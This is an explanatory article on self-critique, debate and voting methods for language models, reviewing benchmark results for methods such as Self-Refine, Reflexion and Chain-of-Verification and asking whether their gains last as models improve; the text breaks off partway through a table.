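# Self-critique and debate methods for language models, and whether their gains last as models improve

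## What is a self-critique scaffold, and what counts as a gain?

A self-critique scaffold is a program that has a language model review and revise its own output before the user sees it. The model drafts an answer, a second request asks it to find faults in the draft, and a third asks for a new version. Related methods have copies of a model debate one another, or collect many attempts and take a vote. None of this requires retraining, so anyone who can send text to a model can try it. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) estimate that the literature on self-correction and verbal feedback has grown from a handful of papers in early 2020 to several hundred. Papers introducing new methods usually report higher scores, but it is less clear how much of the gain comes from the critique and whether a better model would still show it.

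### Models, calls and scaffolds

A language model continues text one token at a time, where a token is about three quarters of an English word. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one, and the two steps repeat until the answer ends. A call is one request and the text returned for it. Providers charge for the tokens a model reads and writes, so cost is usually measured in tokens.

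The software can always pick the most likely token, in which case the same question gets much the same answer every time. It can also pick at random, choosing more likely tokens more often. A setting called temperature controls how often these random picks differ from the most likely token, and at zero they never do. Random sampling lets a single model produce several different solutions to one question.

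Chain-of-thought prompting gets the model to write out its working before it answers. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, placed a few solved examples before each question. One question asked how many apples a cafeteria had if it started with 23, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included the working, it subtracted, added and correctly answered 9. At the time, this method helped only models of around 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, and a rough measure of a model's size). Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical working and did worse than they did without it. Developers now train models to write long working unprompted, and call these reasoning models.

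The underlying model is the language model that answers the calls. The scaffold consists of the prompts and the program that decides which calls to make, what input to give each one and which output to keep. An agent scaffold, which engineers often call a harness, also gives the model tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and lets it act over many steps. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the source code of eleven harnesses, which range from about 100 lines to around a million.

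According to Tayal and colleagues, critique can come from the model itself, outside tools, other copies of the model, a memory of past attempts, or a search over partial solutions. When weighing the evidence, it matters most whether the critique adds new information. In intrinsic self-correction, the model has only the question and its own text to work from. External feedback, such as a failed software test or a search result, gives the model information it did not have when it wrote the draft.

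### One problem, four treatments

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) includes a short word problem that can illustrate all the methods. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. How many gems does it hold? There are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, so the answer is 595.

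A single answer takes one call. The model writes its working and a number, and that number stands.

Drafting, critiquing and revising an answer takes three model calls. Suppose the draft wrongly subtracts 35 from the emeralds as well, giving 245 emeralds and a total of 560. The second call receives the problem and the draft, with an instruction to find faults. If it finds the error, the third call can produce the correct total, 595. But if the draft was already correct and the critique wrongly faults one of its steps, the third call can replace 595 with a wrong answer. Each further round adds two calls. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) ran Self-Refine, a well-known method of this kind, for three rounds, or seven calls.

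A debate between two copies of a model takes six calls if it runs for three rounds, as in Du and colleagues' example. In the first round, one copy answered 595, while the other tried values for the number of rubies and wrongly settled on 225. Each copy then read both solutions and answered again. The first kept its answer, and the second changed to 560. In the third round, both answered 595.

A vote over five samples takes five model calls, none of which uses another's output. If the answers are 595, 560, 595, 225 and 595, a few lines of code return 595, the most common answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced this method, called self-consistency, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, using 40 samples per question. They reasoned that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. The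 method needs answers that a program can compare, so it suits numbers but not essays.

The number of model calls is only a rough measure of compute, because some calls process far more input than others. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared three small models debating for three rounds with nine independent samples, so each method made nine calls. The two methods generated nearly the same number of tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total because the models reread a growing transcript every round.

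### Why a scaffold might help

Suppose a model's single answer to the gem problem was 560 and its revised answer is 595. The second look may have found the mistake, but other differences could also explain the gain. The model used more computation because it wrote several times as much text. It also worked from a different prompt, and an instruction to check each step might have produced 595 in a single call. Scaffolds that collect several attempts can also do well simply by selecting among them. To credit the gain to critique, researchers need to test these other ingredients without it.

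Some forms of extra computation do not help. Wei and colleagues had models print a row of dots, as long as the equation needed to solve the problem, in place of written working. Accuracy stayed about the same as with no working at all. Fresh attempts did help, and more than debate did, when Mirzaei gave 150 grade-school word problems to Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. One answer per problem scored 72.0 per cent, a debate among three copies scored 74.0, and a vote among fresh attempts that used as many generated tokens as the debate scored 79.2.

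An equal-compute comparison like this can turn a gain into a loss. Mirzaei made 36 such comparisons, across several methods, two sets of mathematics problems and models of up to 7 billion parameters. In none of them did the method do significantly better than voting with the same compute. In ten it did significantly worse, though only two of those ten results remain significant under the strictest correction for making so many comparisons. This shows that a gain over a single answer proves little. But these are small models working on mathematics, where voting is strongest, so we can't assume the result holds for the best current models or for open-ended writing.

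*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested the effect of the prompt by giving a single call a larger token allowance and an instruction to work carefully, try several approaches and verify. On a set of difficult exam questions, a Qwen model scored 66.7 per cent with this prompt and wrote 619 tokens per question, compared with 60.7 per cent and 17,401 tokens for debate. The models stopped well short of the larger allowance, so the wording of the prompt probably had more effect than the extra tokens.

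Researchers also test whether the content of a critique contributes to the gain. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) compares feedback with a placebo that has the same form but none of the substance. If the placebo works as well, the substance added nothing. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) examined the feedback that small coding models receive after a program fails its tests. Models shown only their failed program solved fewer problems on the retry than models that started afresh with no feedback. Adding facts from the test run helped, but only enough to offset the harm of showing the old code.

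Selection is the easiest ingredient to test on its own, because the attempts can be held fixed. Mirzaei drew eight answers per problem from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. Choosing the most common answer scored 79.3 per cent, while asking the model to pick the best one scored 71.3 per cent, slightly below its score with a single attempt. The eight answers often included a correct one, but in many of these cases the model picked a wrong one.

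A scaffold can even show a gain when its reflection step never runs. In Reflexion, another method in Mirzaei's comparison, the model reflects and retries only when it judges its own answer wrong. The 1.5-billion-parameter model judged every answer right, so it never reflected, yet it still scored two percentage points higher than with the single-answer method, a difference of three problems in 150.

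### Percentage points and error reduction

Accuracy is the share of questions a system gets right. The usual way to report a gain is to subtract one accuracy from another, which gives percentage points. Error reduction is the share of the original errors that disappear:

error reduction = (new accuracy − old accuracy) ÷ (100 − old accuracy)

Raising accuracy from 50 to 60 per cent is a gain of ten points and raising it from 95 to 96 per cent is a gain of one, but both remove a fifth of the errors (10 of 50 and 1 of 5 per 100 questions). The difference between points gained and share of errors removed matters a lot when the underlying model changes, because a better model leaves fewer errors to remove. Wang and colleagues' 2022 results for voting show how much the two measures can differ. The smallest model they tested was UL2, with 20 billion parameters, and the largest was PaLM, with 540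 billion. ARC-easy consists of school science questions, and GSM8K of arithmetic word problems.

| Model and benchmark | One answer | Vote | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2, ARC-easy | 61.6% | 69.8% | 8.2 | 21% |
| PaLM, ARC-easy | 95.3% | 96.4% | 1.1 | 23% |
| UL2, GSM8K | 4.1% | 7.3% | 3.2 | 3% |
| PaLM, GSM8K | 56.5% | 74.4% | 17.9 | 41% |

On ARC-easy, voting added less than half as many percentage points to the stronger model's accuracy as to the weaker model's, but it removed at least as large a share of the errors. On GSM8K, the stronger model gained more by both measures. A finding that a method "helps less" on better models may therefore mean that the method works less well on them, or only that the benchmark left them less room to improve.

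Error reduction is less reliable near 100 per cent accuracy, where it depends on very few questions. On a test of 150 questions, going from 95 to 96 per cent means one or two more right answers, while Mirzaei's margins of error on a test that size ran from 2.6 to 6.3 points. Some of the remaining errors may also come from wrong official answers in the benchmark, which a method cannot fix. Percentage points are closer to what a user pays for. On 1,000 questions, a rise from 50 to 60 per cent yields 100 more right answers and a rise from 95 to 96 per cent yields 10, though the scaffold may cost the same in both cases.

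A gain near zero can have opposite causes. In *Think More or Read More?* (2026), self-refinement barely improved the weakest model, Llama3.2-3B, which is consistent with a limited ability to correct itself. Qwen and Gemma-3 models had little room to improve on GSM8K because they already answered nearly every question correctly.

### What the benchmarks test

A few benchmarks come up again and again in this literature.

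- GSM8K contains 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, estimated that under 2 per cent were faulty.
- MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam with over 12,000 questions in 14 subjects, by the count in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026). *MMLU-Pro* (2024) raised the number of options from the four of the older MMLU to ten and added more college-level problems.
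- BBEH, short for BIG-Bench Extra Hard, replaces each task in an older reasoning collection with a much harder one that tests the same skill, as *ReSyn* (2026) explains. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) scores models with a harmonic mean, which one weak task can drag down, so the error-reduction formula does not fit its headline figures.
- Humanity's Last Exam has about 2,500 questions by specialists in many academic fields, with short answers that a program or a grader can check.
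- GAIA sets tasks for a general assistant, such as finding a fact through several web pages and files, and each has one short answer.
- SWE-bench Verified has 500 real bug reports and feature requests from software projects. The model must change the code so that the project's tests pass.

The last two normally need an agent scaffold. A plain vote is also awkward on SWE-bench Verified, because two correct repairs can look nothing alike.

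### Whose gain is it?

Adding worked examples to prompts once greatly improved models' arithmetic, and developers then trained that way of working into the models. Weng (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, observes that manual prompt tricks became less central as models improved, but developers still needed to state goals, supply context and evaluate results. Self-critique could likewise fade or remain useful, because a measured gain may come from the method itself or from making up for a weakness that the next model will not have.

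In the gem problem, critique helps by catching a misreading of "twice as many". If a model never misreads the phrase, critique has no such error to fix, and each extra round only risks changing a correct answer to a wrong one. Running a program, however, provides information that even a better model cannot know for certain beforehand. External feedback is therefore more likely than self-critique to remain useful as models improve, though a good enough model may need it less often.

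Gains do not always shrink as models improve. Weng describes a 2023 experiment in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the program it used to improve solutions. Average performance rose over successive rewrites when the underlying model was GPT-4, but fell when it was the weaker GPT-3.5.

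## How do critique-and-revise methods work?

Every critique-and-revise method needs some signal that the first answer has a fault. The signal can be the model's own opinion, the result of a test, or an oracle label (the true answer, which researchers have in an experiment but users do not). Later disputes over these methods are often about which signal a method used. Most of the methods below date from 2023, when researchers tested them on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. These models came before reasoning models, so the scores are out of date, though developers still use the designs.

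### The Self-Refine loop

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, use one model for every step and train nothing. The loop has four steps.

1. **Generate.** The model receives the task and a few solved examples, and writes a draft.
2. **Give feedback.** A new call receives the task, the latest draft and some examples of good feedback, and writes feedback on the draft.
3. **Stop or go on.** The program ends the loop if the feedback contains a stop signal, such as a high enough score, or if the loop has reached its limit of four rounds.
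4. **Refine.** Another call receives the task with every draft and all the feedback so far, and writes a new draft. The loop then returns to step 2.

In symbols, with M for the model, x for the task, y for a draft, fb for feedback, p for a prompt and ‖ for joining texts together:

fbₜ = M(p_feedback ‖ x ‖ yₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = M(p_refine ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ fb₀ ‖ … ‖ yₜ ‖ fbₜ)

The feedback call receives only the latest draft. The refining call receives the whole history, which is meant to keep the model from repeating mistakes but makes the input longer every round. The program normally outputs the last draft. For acronyms, it outputs the draft the model scored highest, because fixing an acronym's spelling could spoil its meaning.

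The example feedback always identifies a particular part of the draft and proposes a change. One draft is a program that uses a loop to add the numbers from 1 to N. The feedback describes the loop as slow and suggests the formula n(n+1)/2, which the next draft uses.

### Gains on seven tasks

Madaan and colleagues tried the loop on seven tasks. Each cell below gives the first draft's score, then the score after Self-Refine.

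| Task | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the sentiment of a review | 8.8 → 30.4 | 11.4 → 43.2 | 3.8 → 36.2 |
| Reply in a conversation | 36.4 → 63.6 | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
| Make code faster | 14.8 → 23.0 | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
| Make code more readable | 37.4 → 51.3 | 27.7 → 63.1 | 27.4 → 56.2 |
| Solve GSM8K word problems | 64.1 → 64.1 | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |
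| Invent an acronym | 41.6 → 56.4 | 27.2 → 37.2 | 30.4 → 56.0 |
| Write a sentence using 20–30 given words | 28.0 → 37.0 | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |

In 2023, the stronger model, GPT-4, gained more points from critique and revision than GPT-3.5 did on every task. But when the task was to write sentences using given words, GPT-4's first drafts scored much lower than GPT-3.5's, which left more room to improve.

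The mathematics scores are the percentage of problems solved, while the conversation scores are the percentage of side-by-side comparisons won by the draft or the revision, so each conversation pair adds up to 100. GPT-4's revised replies won about three in four comparisons. The reported 49-point gain is the difference between the revisions' share of wins and the drafts' share, so it isn't comparable to a 49-point rise in accuracy. The judge was either GPT-4 or one of the paper's own authors, although the authors did not know which version was which.

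Writing tasks suit the loop well. When a sentence must include up to 30 given words, the model can easily leave one out, and a missing word is easy to spot on a second look. Many different replies or acronyms are acceptable, so a revision can improve on a draft that was not wrong. The scoring method may also have contributed to the gain. The feedback step rated acronyms on pronunciation, spelling, relation to the title and positive associations, and the prompt for the GPT-4 judge listed the same four criteria. Revision therefore steered the acronyms toward the judge's criteria, and a single call with those criteria in its prompt might have produced some of the gain.

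The content of the feedback mattered more in sentiment reversal than in acronym generation. In sentiment reversal, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 when it rewrote without feedback. In acronym generation, GPT-3.5's draft scored 41.6, and its rewrites scored 48.0 without feedback, 54.0 with generic feedback and 56.4 with specific feedback, so most of the gain came without specific feedback.

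Madaan and colleagues also tested whether extra attempts could explain the results. Judges preferred ChatGPT's refined output to all four of its independent samples. This is some evidence that refinement helps, but four full rounds of refinement take nine model calls, so the samples may have used less computation.

### Why mathematics gained so little

In mathematics, a model has to find an error before it can fix one, which can be hard because a solution can look consistent even when one step is wrong. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94 per cent of the problems, so it rarely identified anything to revise.

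The models also had trouble correcting errors that had already been identified. In a second test, the program used oracle labels to send only wrong answers for refinement. Accuracy rose from 64.1 to 68.9 per cent for GPT-3.5 and from 74.8 to 76.2 per cent for ChatGPT, which corrected only about 6 per cent of its wrong answers.

Madaan and colleagues examined 35 failures in mathematics and code optimization and traced most of them to the feedback. The feedback misidentified the error's location in 33 per cent of cases and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61 per cent. In the remaining 6 per cent, the feedback was good but the model carried it out badly.

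The loop also needs a model that can follow the prompts. When asked to refine a draft, Vicuna-13B, a small open model of the time, often repeated it or wrote an imaginary conversation. Its mathematics score rose from 24.2 to 40.5 per cent when ChatGPT gave the feedback and refined the drafts, but ChatGPT alone scored 74.8 per cent.

### Revising until the answer is right

In *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*, Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023) dropped the task-specific examples. Their method, Recursive Criticism and Improvement, uses two instructions that fit almost any task: "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", and then "Based on the problems you found, improve your answer". In one problem, the draft gives a mother's earnings, $30,000, as the total for her family. The critique is that everyone's earnings should count, and the new answer is $45,000.

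The loop runs at most twice, using up to five model calls. In the main test, with gpt-3.5-turbo (the model behind ChatGPT), the program compared each answer with the known correct answer, or oracle label, and stopped as soon as they matched. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 78.0 to 85.4 per cent. Because correct answers are never revised, further rounds cannot lower the score. This stopping rule helps most on StrategyQA, where the questions have yes-or-no answers and any change to a wrong answer makes it right. Accuracy there rose from 49 to 62 per cent. Without the labels, accuracy on GSM8K fell to 72.8 per cent, below that of a single answer.

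Kim and colleagues designed the method mainly for operating a computer, where it had no labels. They tested it on MiniWoB++, a set of small web tasks such as ticking boxes or forwarding an email. The model writes a plan, criticises it and rewrites it. It then adjusts each action twice without writing a critique, first to fit the web page and then to fit a format the program can carry out. The program checks the format and requests up to three corrections. On the easier tasks, leaving out this last step cut the success rate by 60 per cent. Some of the benefit therefore came from an outside check on the format of commands, which is simpler than a model judging its own reasoning.

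More critique was not always better. *Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web* (2023) varied the number of critique rounds on the same kind of task. On a task that required clicking the right button, an agent succeeded every time without criticising its plan, but only 84 to 92 per cent of the time with one round of criticism. On a task with checkboxes, one round raised the success rate from 87–94 per cent to 94–100 per cent.

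### Storing a lesson for the next attempt

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) has the model start again after a failure instead of editing its draft. The method divides the work into three roles. An actor attempts the task, and an evaluator decides whether the attempt succeeded. If it failed, a self-reflection call receives the record of the attempt, the verdict and any earlier notes, and writes a short note on what to do differently. The actor reads this note on its next attempt. The program keeps only the latest one to three notes so that they fit in the prompt.

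In one example from ALFWorld, a text game set in a household, an agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. On its first attempt, it found a mug but failed to use the lamp before running out of tries. It then wrote a note saying that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should go there first. On the second attempt, it did so and succeeded.

The evaluator changes from task to task, which makes it hard to speak of Reflexion's gain as one result.

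- **Oracle label.** HotPotQA asks questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The program compared each answer with the true one and allowed a retry if they differed. On 100 questions, agents that could search Wikipedia rose from 26 to 38 per cent with gpt-3.5-turbo and from 39 to 51 with GPT-4.
- **Rule of thumb.** In ALFWorld, the program declared a failure if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. Over repeated trials, an agent built on GPT-3 completed 130 of 134 tasks, 22 percentage points more than an agent that retried without writing notes.
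- **Self-written tests.** For programming, the model wrote up to six tests and the program ran them. On HumanEval, a set of short Python functions, GPT-4 rose from 80 to 91 per cent.

Self-written tests fall between the model's opinion and external feedback, because the program runs the code but the model chooses what to test and may get the expected result wrong. The outcome depended on the quality of the tests. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, Reflexion lowered GPT-4's score from 80.1 to 77.1 per cent. Of the programs that passed the model's own tests, 16 per cent were wrong on MBPP, compared with 1 per cent on HumanEval, so the loop accepted many faulty programs on MBPP.

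Shinn and colleagues measured the effects of the tests and the notes separately on 50 of the hardest HumanEval problems, translated into the programming language Rust. GPT-4 solved 60 per cent in one attempt. With notes but no tests, it solved only 52 per cent, because it could not tell when a program was already right and kept changing it. With tests but no notes, it solved 60 per cent, and with both it solved 68 per cent. Each eight-point difference is only four problems, but the pattern suggests that the notes helped only when a test had first shown that the program was wrong.

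Reflexion did not improve the performance of StarChat-beta, a weaker open model, on HumanEval. It also did not help on WebShop, a simulated online store, where the notes contained no useful new ways to search. Developers still build the method into agents. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a home-automation agent that uses it and keeps at most three notes.

### Checking facts apart from the draft

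A model that rereads its own false statement tends to repeat it. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method that tries to prevent this by controlling which text the model receives at each step. The model drafts an answer, writes questions to check the draft's facts, answers those questions, and then writes a final version. If the draft lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, one question asks where she was born. The model answers Chicago and leaves her out of the final list.

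The versions of the method differ in how they answer the checking questions. The joint version writes and answers them in one call that includes the draft. The two-step version answers them in a separate call without the draft. The factored version gives each question its own call, so the answers cannot influence one another either. A fourth version, factor+revise, adds a call for each question to compare the new answer with the draft.

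A disagreement between two things the same model has written signals an error, without the use of a search engine or database. This can work because a model often answers a short question correctly after getting the same fact wrong in a long answer. When Dhuliawala and colleagues asked Llama 65B, an open model from Meta, for lists of people in a given profession born in a given city, about 17 per cent of the names were right, but the model answered about 70 per cent of the individual checking questions correctly.

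Checking raised the precision of these lists, meaning the share of names that were right, from 17 to 36 per cent, but it did so by shortening them. The average number of wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, and the number of right names fell from 0.59 to 0.38. For biographies, the share of facts that an automatic fact-checker supported rose from 55.9 to 71.4 per cent, while the average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Multiplying these figures shows that unsupported facts fell by about half, from about 7.3 to 3.5 per biography, while supported facts fell only slightly, from about 9.3 to 8.8. Checking did more than remove statements, since it also found more of the right answers on a set of short factual questions.

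Hiding the draft raised the biography score from 60.8 per cent in the joint version to 63.7 per cent in the factored one, and the explicit comparison brought the rest of the gain. Open questions also worked better than yes-or-no ones, perhaps because models tended to agree with whatever claim the question contained.

Asking a model separate questions cannot supply a fact it never learned. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes this objection for engineering, where the needed information is detailed and often changes, and where the model may confirm its own wrong answer.

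### Deciding whether to revise

In the methods described so far, the answering model or an oracle decides whether a draft needs work. *The ART of LLM Refinement* (Shridhar, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) instead uses two smaller trained models for this decision. In its method, Ask, Refine, Trust, an Asker breaks the problem into smaller questions and checks whether the draft answers them all. If it does, the draft is kept. Otherwise, the large model uses the questions to revise the draft, and a Truster chooses between the two versions.

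Both small models learned from labelled answers. For GSM8K, the Asker trained on 35,000 attempts marked right or wrong, and the Truster trained on 15,000 examples of choosing between a right and a wrong solution. At test time the method uses no labels and relies on a trained checker's judgement to detect failures. Training that checker requires similar problems with known answers.

The table gives results on GSM8K with an Asker and a Truster of 13 billion parameters each.

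| Large model | Draft | Ask, Refine, Trust | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 70B | 59.7% | 63.9% | 4.1 | 10% |
| ChatGPT | 77.7% | 82.6% | 4.9 | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 91.9% | 94.1% | 2.2 | 27% |

Shridhar and colleagues describe the gain for GPT-4 as very small, and it is in percentage points, but it is the largest of the three as a share of the errors that remained. On these figures, the method did not become less effective as the model improved.

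Revising every draft lowered accuracy, and the best results came from revising about a third of them. Asking questions was also essential. LLaMA models trained to answer only yes or no on whether to revise, without asking questions, never chose to revise.

The method compares less favorably with simpler uses of the same resources. Before the Truster's choice, ChatGPT scored 82.2 per cent, about the same as a vote over three samples, which needs no training. Training LLaMA 70B directly on the GSM8K problems gave 63.2 per cent, close to the method's score with that model, although training the small models cost about a fifth as much. On StrategyQA, the model also received relevant facts from the dataset when it revised, so those gains do not come from critique alone.

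### Using several critics

In Reflexion, the model that made the mistake also critiques it. Tayal and colleagues call the general problem circularity, because a critic that shares the blind spots of the model that wrote the answer will miss the same errors. Ozer, Wang and colleagues (2025) saw this in *MAR* when they repeated the Reflexion experiments. They got the same 12-point gain on HotPotQA with GPT-3.5 as Shinn and colleagues, but many of the model's notes restated the original error or led to the same faulty loop in the code. In one case, the program was supposed to add up the squares of odd numbers. In its note, the model mistook the function's name, double_the_difference, for the task, and its second attempt was further off than its first.

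Multi-Agent Reflexion replaces the single reflection with a discussion among several critics. After a failure, each critic writes a diagnosis. Their roles include a skeptic and a logician for questions, and a senior engineer and a tester for code. The critics then respond to one another for up to two rounds, and a judge combines their views into one note for the next attempt. All the roles use GPT-3.5, so they change the prompt but not the underlying model's knowledge. GPT-3.5 was already an old model when the paper appeared in December 2025.

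In tests by Ozer and colleagues, a new method scored 47 per cent on HotPotQA, compared with 44 per cent for Reflexion, and 82.6 per cent on HumanEval, compared with 76.4 per cent. Part of the HumanEval gain may come from extra attempts, because they allowed three per problem for the new method and two when they repeated Reflexion.

On HotPotQA, the oracle label again determined when the agent retried. For code, Ozer and colleagues describe running each program against HumanEval's hidden tests, which also determine the final score. If those tests triggered the retries, they gave a more reliable signal than the self-written tests in the original Reflexion. Even an oracle can mislead when it compares text too literally. One agent answered "Stone Brewing Co", which the oracle marked wrong because the official answer was "Stone Brewing". The agent kept searching and had no answer by its fifth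 attempt.

### How many calls do they take?

The number of calls depends on how often the program finds a fault. The counts below follow from each method's design, except those for Multi-Agent Reflexion, which Ozer and colleagues report.

| Method | Signal of failure | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | The model's own feedback | Up to 9 |
| Recursive Criticism and Improvement | The model's own critique, with an oracle label to stop the loop in the main reasoning test | Up to 5 |
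| Reflexion | Oracle label, rule of thumb or self-written tests | For code, 2 at first and 2 more per retry |
| Chain-of-Verification | Conflict between the draft and separate answers | 3 (joint) to 3 + 2n (factor+revise), for n checking questions |
| Ask, Refine, Trust | A trained checker | 1 or 2 to the large model, plus the small models |
| Multi-Agent Reflexion | Oracle label or tests | About 300–400 |

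With ten checking questions, the fullest version of Chain-of-Verification takes 23 calls, but the program can send many of them at once, which shortens the wait. Self-Refine and Reflexion have to work in sequence because each draft depends on the last critique. An agent that searches the web also makes several calls per attempt, so Reflexion takes far more calls in total for web search than for code.

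Multi-Agent Reflexion makes about three times as many model calls as Reflexion. GPT-3.5 scored 82.6 per cent on HumanEval with this method, while GPT-4 scored 81.7 per cent without reflection in the same study.

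## Can a model find its own mistakes without outside help?

Self-Refine hardly changed mathematics scores, and Recursive Criticism and Improvement lowered them once Kim and colleagues removed the oracle labels. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested whether this weakness was general. They had four models review and revise their answers to reasoning questions, without any outside information. After two rounds, accuracy had fallen in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. Later work has found ways to avoid most of this loss, but simply asking a model to check its answer still rarely helps much.

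### The three-call test

One round of the test takes three model calls (answer, review and new answer), and two rounds take five. The model alone decides whether to keep its answer.

The benchmarks were GSM8K, HotpotQA (without access to Wikipedia) and CommonSenseQA, which has five-option questions about everyday knowledge. The last column below gives the scores when oracle labels were used to stop the loop once the answer was correct.

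| Model | Benchmark | First answer | One round | Two rounds | With oracle labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |
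| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% | not tested |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% | not tested |
| Llama-2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | not tested |
| Llama-2 70B | CommonSenseQA | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% | not tested |

Some of these losses are too small to mean much. Every model except GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions each from GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, so GPT-4-Turbo's final loss of 1.5 points on GSM8K is three questions. But Llama-2 lost more than 25 points on each benchmark and GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA halved after one round, which is far too much to be chance. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in CommonSenseQA are often loosely relevant to the question, so a prompt to look for problems can push the model toward another option.

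On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept about three quarters of its first answers after reviewing them. When it changed one, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one. In one problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, and four yogurts cost $5. The model correctly worked out that 30 days of yogurt cost $75, but when reviewing its answer, it wrongly identified a mistake in the calculation.

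The oracle column shows where the gains in earlier papers came from. On CommonSenseQA, the stopping rule accounts for most of the gain by itself. A program could keep GPT-3.5's right answers and replace each wrong one with a random pick from the options not yet tried. The first retry would be right one time in four, and a second retry, where needed, one time in three. Together they would correct half of the wrong answers and raise the score from 75.8 to 87.9 per cent without critique, compared with the 89.7 per cent GPT-3.5 reached with it.

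Huang and colleagues found a different problem in the Self-Refine test where a model must write sentences using 20 to 30 given words. The prompt for the first draft did not make clear that every word had to appear, so the feedback step supplied part of the task description. When they put that requirement in the first prompt, GPT-3.5's drafts scored 81.8, above the 67.0 that Madaan and colleagues had reported after revision. Revising these drafts lowered the score to 75.1.

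### Detecting, locating and repairing an error

To revise an answer successfully, a model has to detect that the answer is wrong, locate the faulty step and repair it. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the models could not reliably tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Repair was at least partly possible. When oracle labels identified the wrong answers, GPT-3.5 corrected about a third of them on GSM8K, although some of those corrections may have come only from luck on another attempt.

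Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested separately whether models can find errors and whether they can correct them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by PaLM 2, a Google model, to five kinds of puzzle, and labelled the first logical error, if any, in each. People labelled the solutions for four of the five kinds and agreed almost perfectly, so the errors were not subtle. Yet GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, correctly located the error or reported that there was none only 52.9 per cent of the time.

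Tyen and colleagues tried three ways of asking models to find mistakes in a solution: asking about the whole solution at once, asking about each step, and asking the model to reason about each step. As the checks became more detailed, the models reported more mistakes in solutions that had none. Tyen and colleagues attribute this to each extra check giving the model another chance to report an error.

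The repair test gave PaLM 2 the true location of the first error. The program kept the steps before it, sampled up to eight new versions of the faulty step until one differed from the original, and had the model finish the solution from there. This repaired between 18 and 44 per cent of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle. Restarting from a random step repaired between 5 and 22 per cent, so knowing the location helped. But the paper's title overstates the model's ability to repair errors, because most of the wrong answers stayed wrong. Giving the model the location also told it that an error existed, so it didn't have to detect one itself.

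Reasoning models are much better at locating errors. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) ran the same test on several of them, including OpenAI's o3, in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* The table compares o3 with GPT-4's best result from the three ways of asking, and also shows PaLM 2's repairs.

| Puzzle | GPT-4 locates | o3 locates | PaLM 2 repairs, true location | PaLM 2 repairs, random location |
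|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 44.3% | 64.3% | 23.5% | 11.8% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 90.7% | 92.0% | 43.9% | 20.4% |
| Logical deduction | 67.7% | 82.7% | 36.9% | 21.6% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 44.0% | 91.0% | 18.0% | 10.6% |
| Closing nested brackets | 44.3% | 88.7% | 18.1% | 5.2% |

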